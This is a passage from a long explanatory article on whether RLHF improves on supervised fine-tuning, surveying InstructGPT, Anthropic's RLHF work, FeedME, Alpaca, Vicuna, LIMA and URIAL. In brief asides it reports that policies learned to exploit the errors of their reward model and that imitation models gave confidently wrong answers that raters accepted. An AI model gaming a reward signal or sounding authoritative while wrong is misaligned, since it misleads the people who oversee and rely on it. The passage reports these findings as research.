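|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | −12.2 | −8.4 | −3.9 | +1.5 | −1.6 | −14.0 |
| QuAC (F1) | −0.1 | +1.4 | +3.4 | −4.1 | −2.5 | −12.8 |
| DROP (F1) | −1.6 | +0.9 | +0.6 | −2.2 | −3.9 | −8.1 |
| French to English (BLEU) | −6.6 | −3.7 | −4.9 | −3.1 | −1.8 | −8.5 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy, %) | −3.4 | −2.0 | −5.0 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +1.8 |

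SFT also had an alignment tax, which on SQuADv2 was largest for the smallest model. RL, by contrast, hurt performance by far the most at 175 billion parameters on four of the five tests, and helped slightly at every size on the fifth. These results show no model size above which RL stops hurting performance.

The largest model may have been tuned less well than the others, so these results don't show that RL generally harms large models more. Ouyang and colleagues had the compute to try only two learning rates for it, compared with a wider search for the others. The type of test probably matters too. HellaSwag only requires picking an option, but the four tests with large losses score the model's text by its overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer phrased as a full sentence can lose points for its extra words.

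The pretraining term repaired most of this damage. With worked examples, the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model scored 69.9 on SQuADv2, compared with 69.8 for GPT-3 and 52.0 for plain PPO. It beat GPT-3 by 2.9 points on HellaSwag but trailed it by 1.9 points on DROP and 3.2 on translation.

PPO-ptx recovered less of the lost performance when prompts contained no worked examples. GPT-3's DROP score of 27.5 fell to 15.8 after SFT and 13.1 after plain PPO, and PPO-ptx raised it only to 15.2. Most of the loss occurred during SFT, so RL was not the main cause.

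Strengthening the KL penalty did not replace the need for pretraining data. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the team raised the penalty to a hundred times its usual strength and applied it to drift from GPT-3 itself. The benchmark losses remained, and the reward fell significantly. This makes sense because the penalty applies only to answers to the prompts used in RL, so it does little to stop the model changing elsewhere, whereas pretraining text covers a much wider range.

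Truthfulness is the one measure on which OpenAI's smallest model looks like an exception. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, human judges found that RL models generally gave more answers that were both true and informative than GPT-3 did, but the 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size. The pretraining term in PPO-ptx may have undone the gain from RL, since an automatic scorer rated 52% of answers from the plain PPO model of that size as true and informative, against 29% for PPO-ptx. This explanation is tentative because the automatic scorer overstated PPO's gains.

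### Anthropic's assistant without demonstrations

Anthropic skipped the stage in which people write example answers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained seven models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. They covered more sizes than OpenAI did, including much smaller ones, which makes their models better suited to finding a size threshold.

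The models did not go into RL as plain base models. They first went through context distillation, which trains a model to behave as if it had a certain prompt in front of it. The prompt was a set of example conversations with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Anthropic ran its 52-billion-parameter model with this prompt, recorded its predictions for each next token, and trained models of every size to make the same predictions without the prompt. If $c$ is the prompt and $x_{<t}$ the text so far, the loss at each token is

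$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{52B}}(\cdot \mid c, x_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big).$$

Half of the text came from pretraining data and half from the question-and-answer network StackExchange, with a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply. The models therefore saw good answers written by people, but they learned to match the large model's predictions about those answers instead of copying them. Bai and colleagues regard the procedure as much closer to prompting than to SFT on demonstrations.

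The feedback came from crowdworkers who chatted with a model, saw two replies at each turn and picked the more helpful one. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The main dataset contained 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons. Anthropic gave the workers little guidance on what counts as helpful, and the workers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time. Anthropic then used PPO to train each model against a preference (reward) model, with a KL penalty so small that the researchers thought it might be unnecessary.

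Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers preferred the models after RLHF, even those with about a billion parameters or fewer, compared with 52 billion for the largest. They found this interesting because 52-billion-parameter models had written almost all the replies in the feedback data, so the preference model's training data contained very little of the kind of text that small models produce.

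Preference scores plotted against model size formed roughly parallel lines for models before and after RLHF. RL therefore improved small models about as much as large ones, at least on the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess in which a given gap in scores always corresponds to the same win rate. If RL needed a large model to produce answers that people prefer, the gap between the lines should have widened with size.

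A regularity in the training runs points the same way. For much of training, a model's reward rose in proportion to the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model. Bai and colleagues explain this with a short argument about small changes. Suppose training moves the policy a small distance $\epsilon$ in some direction. The reward changes in proportion to $\epsilon$, because nothing had optimised the starting model for reward and it is unlikely to sit at a peak. The KL divergence is zero at the start and can't be negative, so it grows with $\epsilon^2$. Hence

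$$\Delta r \propto \epsilon \propto \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}.$$

The argument explains the shape of each curve but not its slope, which could have differed between models. When policies of different sizes trained against the same preference model, their curves were roughly parallel. A larger policy started from a higher reward but gained about as much as a small one for the same amount of change. Small models were harder to keep stable, however, and the team cut some runs short.

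Anthropic had no SFT baseline, but one of its tests gives some evidence on whether demonstrations would have been enough. The researchers hired professional writers to compose good assistant replies and asked crowdworkers to compare them with replies from the best RLHF models. The crowdworkers preferred the helpful and harmless model's replies to the writers' 56% of the time, and those of a model trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time. A model that imitated the writers perfectly would have scored 50%, so RL at least matched what imitation could achieve. Bai and colleagues warn that many of the writers' prompts were easy, and that a skilled human assistant would probably still be much more useful in practice.

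Fresh feedback also helped. Anthropic updated its preference models and policies about once a week and collected new comparisons on the latest models' answers. To check that the improvement didn't come only from more data, the team trained one model on about 44,000 early comparisons and another on the same number, split evenly among early data, best-of-n samples and samples from RL models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. A fixed set of demonstrations can't adapt in this way to a model's current mistakes.

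### Where benchmark accuracy crossed over

Bai and colleagues then used seven benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and text completion to check whether RLHF had damaged other abilities. When the prompt contained no worked examples (zero-shot), RLHF lowered average accuracy in the small models and raised it in the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. These two large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. With worked examples (few-shot), they did about as well as their base models.

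The paper shows the accuracies only as charts. It puts the boundary at about 10 billion parameters, but Anthropic tested no models between roughly 3 and 13 billion. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment research on small models alone could reach wrong conclusions about large ones. For example, a team with no models above 3 billion parameters would have concluded that RLHF makes models less capable.

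The bonus in the large models probably came from RLHF making their existing abilities easier to use. If RLHF had taught them new knowledge or skills, some advantage should have remained when both models' prompts included worked examples, but the advantage disappeared.

An experiment with code supports this reading. Anthropic applied the same RLHF training, which contained almost no code, to models already fine-tuned on Python, then asked them to complete Python functions. Again the small models got worse and the large ones got better. But the large model did slightly better still without RLHF, when it was given a prompt with a few example conversations.

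Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the difference between small and large models. The multiple-choice prompts listed all the options, a format that tends to help large models and hurt small ones. Bai and colleagues say this makes some of the jumps between model sizes look misleadingly sudden. They also suggest that the larger models may have benefited because the feedback data was collected with 52-billion-parameter models.

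### Whether RL itself has a size threshold

Neither experiment found a model size below which RL failed to produce answers people preferred. OpenAI saw a benefit at 1.3 billion parameters, and Anthropic saw one at about a billion or below. Only OpenAI's result is evidence that RL improves on SFT at that size, because Anthropic's models had learned from a distilled prompt instead of demonstrations.

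Benchmark accuracy did show a threshold in model size at Anthropic, but the comparison was between a base model and one trained with both context distillation and RL. Distillation alone could have produced much of the pattern, because it trains the effect of a prompt into the model, and Askell and colleagues had already found that such a prompt made small models worse at writing code and large ones better. FLAN's SFT had shown a similar split by size, and neither experiment involved RL.

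Bai and colleagues attribute the crossover to larger models learning from fewer fine-tuning examples and forgetting less of what they knew. This explanation would apply equally to models trained on demonstrations, so a small model's loss of accuracy after RLHF is not a reason to choose SFT instead.

OpenAI's scores separate the two stages, and they don't reproduce Anthropic's pattern. HellaSwag is the only one of Anthropic's seven benchmarks that OpenAI also used. Without worked examples, OpenAI's models trained with plain PPO scored below GPT-3 at every size, by 4.2, 2.7 and 3.8 points from smallest to largest. Those trained with PPO-ptx, which mixes in pretraining data, scored above it at every size, by 0.3, 1.7 and 2.6 points. On this test, the pretraining data determined whether RLHF lowered or raised scores, and model size affected only how large the gain was.

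The size of the reward model may matter more than the size of the policy. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used one to train policies and the other to check them. The two models' scores agreed early in training but later diverged, as the policies learned to exploit the first model's errors. Larger reward models were more robust to this. When each policy was trained against a reward model of its own size, the small policies eventually scored poorly under the 52-billion-parameter reward model.

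Training on more comparisons can partly make up for using a smaller reward model. In a formula the team fitted to its helpfulness data, multiplying the number of comparisons by a given factor raised the reward model's accuracy about twice as much as multiplying the model's size by the same factor. A small model can also learn from a larger reward model, as OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter model did, so even if a reliable reward model had to be a certain size, the model trained with it could be smaller.

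## Alpaca and the case for demonstrations alone, 2022 to 2023

Late in 2022, OpenAI published an index of its models for researchers. It showed that the company had trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, its main instruction-following models until then, with a method it called FeedME, and not with RLHF as many users had believed. FeedME is SFT on demonstrations written by people and on model-written answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Only text-davinci-003, released on 28 November 2022, was trained with PPO against a reward model, the method in the InstructGPT paper.

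The disclosure suggested that SFT might be enough. A few months later, a Stanford model called Alpaca, trained for under $600 on answers copied from text-davinci-003, seemed to match that model. Both pieces of evidence are weaker than they look, because human feedback had already shaped some of the answers in the models' training data.

### How much feedback FeedME contains

FeedME uses the SFT loss, but part of its data comes from a kind of rejection sampling in which people do the scoring. Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the earlier models write answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $h(x, y)$ be the chance that a labeller rates it 7 out of 7. Among the answers that OpenAI keeps, the share of $y$ is

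$$\pi_{\text{kept}}(y \mid x) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\, h(x, y)}{\sum_{y'} q(y' \mid x)\, h(x, y')}.$$

This has the same form as the optimum of the penalised RL objective, with $q$ in place of the reference model and $\log h$ in place of $r/\beta$. In the moon-landing example, suppose labellers give top marks to half of the simple explanations, a tenth of the explanations pitched at adults and none of the lists of further requests. Among the kept answers, the probabilities change from 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.77, 0.23 and 0.

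Unlike with PPO, a model trained with FeedME doesn't learn from its own attempts as it trains. The answers come from other models, and the data leaves out the bad ones. When asked which models had written the top-rated answers, Jan Leike said they were "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. He didn't say how OpenAI had trained those models, so some may have gone through PPO.

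FeedME is SFT under a narrow definition of RL and RL under a broad one, and by early 2023 people were using "RLHF" in both senses. A model trained with FeedME is therefore good evidence that useful instruction following doesn't require PPO, but poor evidence that it doesn't require feedback.

### A mistaken explanation and an accusation

The mix-up caused an error in one much-discussed analysis. The LessWrong writer janus had noticed that text-davinci-002 often assigned very high probability to one answer where many would have been reasonable, a loss of variety known as mode collapse, and had blamed RLHF in the title of a post. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus withdrew the explanation and apologised for spreading it. For months, janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people, and none had objected.

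The observations still stood, but they now showed that a model can lose variety without PPO. One possible reason, given by the formula above, is that keeping only top-rated answers concentrates probability on fewer of them. Another, suggested by a commenter on the correction, is that an RLHF model with the same habits wrote the samples and fine-tuning merely copied those habits. A second commenter doubted that outsiders could settle this with OpenAI's models, because they don't know what data the models learned from.

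In February 2025, a LessWrong post, *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF*, called the episode "a pretty definitive case of lying". One commenter disagreed with the word "lying" because OpenAI had never explicitly claimed that text-davinci-002 was the model from the paper. The commenter conceded that a careless reader could easily think so and that the organisation did little to correct the impression, though individual researchers did more. A response challenged the commenter to name anyone who had read the documentation correctly between the January 2022 announcement and the model index, which it dated to October. It accused OpenAI of lying, or at least of being extremely misleading, for those ten months.

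In the main text of the announcement, OpenAI presented RLHF as the core technique behind the InstructGPT models and said these models were now the default for its customers. In a footnote, it added that the deployed versions used a "similar but slightly different training method", which a forthcoming publication would describe. The footnote makes it hard to accuse OpenAI of lying, but "misleading" seems fair, because replacing PPO with SFT on highly rated answers is more than a slight difference to anyone studying RLHF.

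This affects any outside study that used text-davinci-001 or text-davinci-002 as an example of RLHF, but the InstructGPT paper's own results are unaffected because its labellers judged models that had been trained with PPO.

### What changed with text-davinci-003

Once the training methods were public, comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 seemed a natural way to test what PPO adds, since both models belonged to the GPT-3.5 series. Scale AI, which supplied OpenAI with human feedback for the newer model, compared the two in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*. On 250 Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, with four worked examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 classified 87.2% correctly and text-davinci-002 91.6%, a difference of eleven reviews. Without examples, the newer model's accuracy was more than 30% higher than the older model's, and about equal to the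 older model's accuracy with examples. This resembles Anthropic's finding that the benchmark advantage of its large RLHF models disappeared when prompts contained worked examples.

The newer model was also much better at rhyme and metre. Its answers were about 65% longer, and when asked for a one-sentence summary it averaged 42 words, compared with 23 for the older model. Length may have helped it in human comparisons, as it did for OpenAI's summarisation models.

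Leike similarly wrote that text-davinci-003 "scores higher on human preference ratings without being fundamentally more capable" than its base model, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, argued that imitation learning worked nearly as well as RLHF for commercial purposes at the time, though he expected RLHF to become more important. In the comments, he called the difference between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 modest.

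One commenter objected that ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, owed most of its success to RLHF. Christiano thought that supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. The commenter replied that good dialogues would have been much harder to produce, and that RLHF gives developers finer control, such as over controversial statements. Others attributed ChatGPT's popularity to its free and convenient chat window.

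Comparing the two OpenAI models can't settle the argument, because text-davinci-003 may have had better data as well as PPO. Another commenter pointed out OpenAI's warning that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time. The exchange does raise the practical question of where a developer would get enough good demonstrations.

### A base model as its own teacher

One answer was to have a language model write them. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used the largest GPT-3 base model for this. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one example of an input and a correct answer. They then grew this pool by repeating four steps:

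1. Show GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six written by people and two by the model in earlier rounds, and have it continue with new ones.
2. Have it decide whether each new instruction describes a classification task.
3. Have it write an input and an answer. For classification tasks it chooses the answer first and then writes an input to fit, because otherwise the inputs were lopsided. Asked for sentences in which to find grammatical errors, for example, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical ones.
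4. Discard faulty examples, and add an instruction to the pool only if its word overlap with every existing one, measured by ROUGE, is below 0.7.

The process produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. One of the researchers checked a sample of 200 and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable, and only 54% of the examples were sound in every part.

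Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this material nevertheless worked well. On 119 unseen language tasks, its ROUGE score rose from 6.8 to 39.9, compared with 40.8 for text-davinci-001. Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 instructions for more practical tasks, such as drafting emails and writing programs, and judged the answers themselves. The share of acceptable answers was only 5% lower than for text-davinci-001. Most of the benefit came from the first 16,000 instructions.

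A model can improve this much by copying answers of which two-fifths are wrong because even a wrong answer shows what an answer looks like and where it ends. The base model had usually produced irrelevant or repetitive text and did not stop when it should have. Wang and colleagues also note that most of the faulty examples had the right format or were partly correct.

*Self-Instruct* is better evidence for SFT than Alpaca. Its teacher was a base model and nobody scored the answers, so the process involved no RL, even in the broad sense. However, the resulting model came close only to OpenAI's oldest FeedME model. Wang and colleagues found text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 impressive on the same instructions, and suggested that using a reward model to select better answers might improve their method.

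### Alpaca's $600 and 179 comparisons

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) kept the 175 seed tasks but used a different teacher model, text-davinci-003, to write new instructions and answers. The simplified process generated 20 instructions at a time and produced 52,000 demonstrations for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model that Meta had recently released, took three hours on eight A100 GPUs and cost less than $100.

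That is one GPU-day of training, compared with 320 for the RL run of OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model, though the hardware and the task were different. The recipe appealed to university researchers, who could now make their own assistant without a reward model, hired labellers or PPO.

Five student authors then did a blind comparison of answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 to the practical instructions from *Self-Instruct*. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89, a result that left Taori and colleagues "quite surprised".

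A win rate of 90 in 179 is 50.3%. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.503 \times 0.497}{179}} \approx 0.037,$$

so the 95% confidence interval is about 50.3% plus or minus 7.3 points, or 43% to 58%. The test rules out a large gap in either direction, at least for these judges and prompts. It has little power to detect a small one. By the lower estimate in the previous section, InstructGPT beat its SFT counterpart 58% to 60% of the time, which means that the SFT model won 40% to 42%. The Alpaca interval only just excludes a deficit of that size.

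The calculation also accounts only for chance. There were only five judges, and they had built one of the two models. The test set contains 252 instructions, so if they compared one pair of answers for each, 73 comparisons are missing from the total. These may have been ties, but the announcement includes no explanation. The instructions may also have been too easy. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which introduced another LLaMA-based chatbot, noted that the best chatbots of the time could answer them so well that people had trouble telling the answers apart.

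Taori and colleagues called their evaluation preliminary and acknowledged that it covered only single requests, not longer conversations, and might be limited in scale and diversity. They also reported that Alpaca often made up facts, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which the city had not been since 1974. The team considered the model unfit for general use because it lacked adequate safety measures, and later closed the public demo, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

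Some readers drew a broader conclusion from the tie. The LessWrong post *Alpaca: A Strong Open-Source Instruction-Following Model*, which linked to the announcement, contrasted Alpaca's SFT with text-davinci-003's RLHF and took the result as apparent confirmation that "while RLHF improves performance it is not essential".

### What the teacher contributed

However, Alpaca learned from answers written by an RLHF model. Reward training had shaped those answers, even though Alpaca itself never received a score. Alpaca therefore shows that a small model can cheaply copy an RLHF model's behaviour on ordinary requests, but not that anyone could have produced that behaviour without RLHF in the first place.

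*Self-Instruct* gives a rough measure of how much the teacher mattered. Wang and colleagues kept their instructions and inputs, had text-davinci-003 rewrite all the answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 again. The new model did 10% better in human evaluation than the one trained on GPT-3's own answers. Not all of that gain came from RL, since text-davinci-003 also had a stronger base model than the original teacher. Isolating the effect of RL would require running the same process with two teachers that differed only in whether they had been trained with PPO, which neither team did.

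Other groups tried to do without a stronger teacher. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), a base model writes its own training instructions, using prompts that steer it towards a wider range of topics and adversarial requests. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA on a small set of demonstrations, then used it to generate instructions that existing human-written web documents would answer and to select the best pairs for further fine-tuning. After two rounds, the model scored higher on the Alpaca leaderboard than every other LLaMA-based model that did not rely on distilled data.

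This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Human-written text can evidently supply good demonstrations without an RLHF model behind them. But the comparison excludes models that learned from a stronger teacher, and the selection step is itself a kind of feedback, though it comes from the model rather than from people.

A company training the world's best model also can't use distillation, because it has no better model to copy. It must pay people to write demonstrations, select among its models' own answers or use RL, so Alpaca's success is weak evidence about what OpenAI should have done in 2022.

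Later research suggests that a teacher model passes on more than the content of its answers. *Imprinting* (October 2026) trained student models on correct answers to ordinary tasks from teachers with contrasting attitudes to safety and pragmatism. It found that the students' behaviour could shift along with their skills, even when teacher and student came from different model families. If this also held in 2023, filtering a teacher's answers for correctness would not have removed the influence of its RL.

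### Copying style and copying knowledge

Vicuna further raised expectations for copying stronger models. LMSYS fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, at a training cost of about $300. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, scored the answers to 80 questions, and Vicuna's total was 92% of ChatGPT's. In its announcement, LMSYS rounded this to "more than 90%" of ChatGPT's quality and called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific".

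The percentage makes weak models look good. By the same method, the untuned LLaMA 13B had 74% of Vicuna's quality and a 13-billion-parameter Alpaca had 83%, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna to these models on more than 90% of the questions. GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer at least as good as ChatGPT's on 45% of the questions, which is a more informative measure.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested what such models had learned. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of data. Their broad dataset combined about 50,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a public research collection and 10,000 exchanges from chatbots on Discord servers. About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts.

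The crowdworkers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the same kind of training didn't improve the base models' scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), factual questions (Natural Questions) and programming (HumanEval), and sometimes lowered them. Adding more imitation data didn't help, but using a larger base model improved both the benchmark scores and the ratings.

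The researchers also built a narrow dataset for Natural Questions by having ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of the test.

| Score on Natural Questions | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
| After SFT on broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| After SFT on 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the narrow data closed about a third of the gap for the smaller model and almost two-thirds for the larger one. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying a specific ability is much more feasible than copying everything a model can do.

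The format of the answers probably explains part of the table. The test counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a chatty reply fails even if it contains the right name. The models learned to write conversationally from the broad data and to answer in a few words from the narrow data. It seems unlikely that 6,000 examples supplied many of the facts needed for the test, or that the broad data erased two-fifths of what the 7-billion-parameter model knew. Gudibande and colleagues attribute such losses to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The lack of improvement across all three tests is harder to explain by format, since MMLU is multiple-choice.

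The crowdworkers missed the difference because the models had become very good at sounding like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the model trained on the most data did so 81% of the time, and a second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt did so 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%, the same as ChatGPT's.

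In one example, a user asks how actor-critic methods, which add a learned estimate of future reward to the policy gradient, improve on REINFORCE. Like ChatGPT, the imitation model gives an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but its explanation is entirely wrong. A rater would need to know some RL to notice. The researchers had also removed programming prompts from the human evaluation because crowdworkers couldn't judge them reliably, so the ratings didn't cover one of the areas where the models had failed to improve.

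This also applies to Alpaca. Its judges were researchers rather than crowdworkers, but they too compared answers side by side, and Alpaca also often stated false things fluently. Two models can tie in such a test even if they differ substantially in knowledge.

"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" had no RL condition, so it could not show that RL works better than SFT, though critics of SFT have sometimes cited it as evidence for RL. Its imitation models were all trained by SFT, and they trailed ChatGPT on the benchmarks mainly because they had learned less in pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues recommend building better base models. They also list the absence of RLHF as a possible confounder, since using ChatGPT to provide feedback, and not just answers to copy, might have worked better. There is little reason to think feedback would have closed the gap in knowledge. In OpenAI's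 experiments, RL without pretraining data mixed in had lowered the largest model's scores on most benchmarks.

The study is fairly favourable to SFT for instruction following. The base models often ignored instructions, while the fine-tuned ones stayed on task, produced less toxic text and learned to decline some requests as ChatGPT did. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a group with an equally good base model could easily copy another model's manner and behaviour without paying for demonstrations. They share the view that fine-tuning mainly draws out what a model already knows. The LIMA study tested that view the same month with only 1,000 demonstrations.

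Imitation can transfer knowledge as well as style when the training data contain that knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) examined student models that had learned mathematics from stronger reasoning models. It measured their accuracy on a single attempt and their capability, meaning the chance that at least one of many attempts is right. Copying a teacher's reasoning patterns raised accuracy, but capability rose only when the teacher's answers also contained new knowledge. The 2023 models had copied general conversation, which contains little of the knowledge that the benchmarks tested.

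The main evidence missing was a direct comparison of SFT with PPO. Neither *Alpaca* nor *The False Promise* trained an SFT model further with PPO and measured the difference. The Stanford group soon did so and found that PPO improved on SFT.

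## How few demonstrations are enough: LIMA and its successors, 2023 to 2025

Alpaca learned from 52,000 answers written by an RLHF model. Two months later, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported in *LIMA* that they had made a better assistant from only 1,000 demonstrations, with no teacher model and no rewards. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. The strongest version of the case for SFT follows from this hypothesis, since if it is true, a small set of demonstrations should be enough and RLHF should add little.

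### A thousand careful examples

The training set contained 400 questions with their top-voted answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 wikiHow articles, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 50 items from an academic collection of tasks. The researchers wrote the remaining 200 prompts and their answers themselves. To keep only answers that sounded like a helpful assistant, they dropped Stack Exchange answers that were short or in the first person. They then fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on this set.

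Choosing examples by votes or by hand is a kind of feedback, but nobody scored LIMA's own answers to train it, which makes the experiment an unusually clean test of learning by copying. The team did use its judgement to decide when to stop training, because the usual measure, how well the model predicts held-out text, was misleading. The model's predictions of Stack Exchange text got worse as its answers got better.

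Crowdworkers compared LIMA with other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 65% of comparisons with text-davinci-003, 58% with Google's Bard, 46% with Anthropic's Claude and 43% with GPT-4. Excluding ties, LIMA won roughly 54% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003 and 29% of those with GPT-4. A sample of 300 has a margin of error of nearly six points, so the lead over text-davinci-003 could be due to chance.

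LIMA also had a different base model from these rivals, so we can't tell from the comparisons what RL would have added to it. The only competitor with the same base was a 65-billion-parameter version of Alpaca, which the team trained on the original 52,000 demonstrations. Crowdworkers preferred LIMA, which is good evidence for choosing demonstrations carefully. The length of LIMA's answers may have contributed to that preference, since the answers it was trained on averaged nearly 700 tokens.

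Zhou and colleagues tested the quality and quantity of training examples separately on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions also worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. But using up to sixteen times as many filtered examples did not improve the grade. Training the small model was more stable with at least 2,000 examples, so it used data less efficiently than the large one.

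The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from tests of conversation. LIMA's training data contained no dialogues, and in six of ten test conversations the model stopped following instructions within three exchanges. When the team retrained it with 30 dialogues added, failed replies fell from 15 of 42 to 1 of 46. Thirty examples can hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so most of the ability must have come from pretraining.

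Refusals were harder to teach this way. With 13 refusals in its training data, LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. It recommended a drug to a user who planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than commercial products and that an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt can produce a weak answer. RL should be most useful for these occasional failures because it can penalise a model's own bad answers. Comparing only one answer per prompt will miss many of these failures.

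### Alignment by prompt alone

Later in 2023, in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues examined what tuning changes. They had a tuned model write an answer, then checked how highly its base model ranked each token, given the same preceding text. On average, 77.7% of the tuned model's tokens were the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Most of the exceptions concerned style or safety, such as "However", "Here" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size were mostly the base model's first choices.

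In all three pairs of models that Lin and colleagues compared, fewer than 8% of tokens fell outside the top three. One tuned model had gone through RLHF and the other two only SFT, so by this measure RLHF did not change the base model much more than SFT did.

Counting tokens understates the change, however. The base model was given the tuned model's text so far and only had to predict the next token. If the two models agreed on each token independently 77.7% of the time, the base model would write the same 20-token answer only 0.6% of the time. A single early token can also decide whether the answer is a refusal, and in arithmetic one changed digit can make the answer wrong.

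Lin and colleagues then tried to get the same behaviour without training. Their prompt, URIAL, consists of general instructions and three example answers, 1,011 tokens in all. They scored the responses to 1,000 prompts, using GPT-4 for five qualities, such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT for safety.

| Average score out of 5 | Simple prompt | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (RLHF) |
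| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (RLHF) |

URIAL beat the tuned versions of the two stronger base models but not the tuned version of the weakest. Lin and colleagues still recommend tuning for tasks such as coding and mathematics.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (2024) tested URIAL with more models on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. On the first turn, URIAL matched the official tuned version only for Llama-2 70B and Mistral 7B, both from the original study. It did significantly worse on the second turn, perhaps because the prompt contains no example of a longer conversation. LIMA had the same weakness before it was trained on 30 dialogues.

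URIAL also drew indirectly on RLHF. Lin and colleagues modelled its example answers on ChatGPT's, which restate the question, list the main points and end with a friendly summary. They presume that ChatGPT's frequent use of lists came from a reward model trained on human feedback. URIAL's success, like Alpaca's, therefore doesn't show that a developer could have found this style without feedback.

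### Style and accuracy

URIAL's results show how much presentation affects judges' scores. Llama-2 7B scored 3.18 with ordinary example answers in the prompt and 4.33 with URIAL's restyled answers and general instructions, although its knowledge had not changed. About a third of the gain came from the safety score.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found a case where a judge preferred the much less accurate model. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. On GSM8K's test problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the mathematics copy 46.5%. GPT-4o, given LIMA's own judging instructions, preferred the LIMA copy's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the mathematics copy's on 0.24%. However, on questions that require combining several facts, the judge preferred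 the more accurate model. LIMA's original test leaned towards advice and creative writing, where presentation is a larger part of quality.

The same team fine-tuned models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples per task. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. (The law can't hold indefinitely, since accuracy stops at 100%.) In mathematics and multi-step questions, the models had mostly learned the required format after 100 examples, but their reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. Larger models gained more from additional examples. On instruction following, the trend was less regular than on reasoning and code.

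These results are evidence against the claim that a thousand demonstrations are enough, at least for tasks with right answers, but not against SFT itself, since SFT produced every gain that Raghavendra and colleagues measured. A developer could accept all the results and conclude that the best way to improve a model is to buy more demonstrations.

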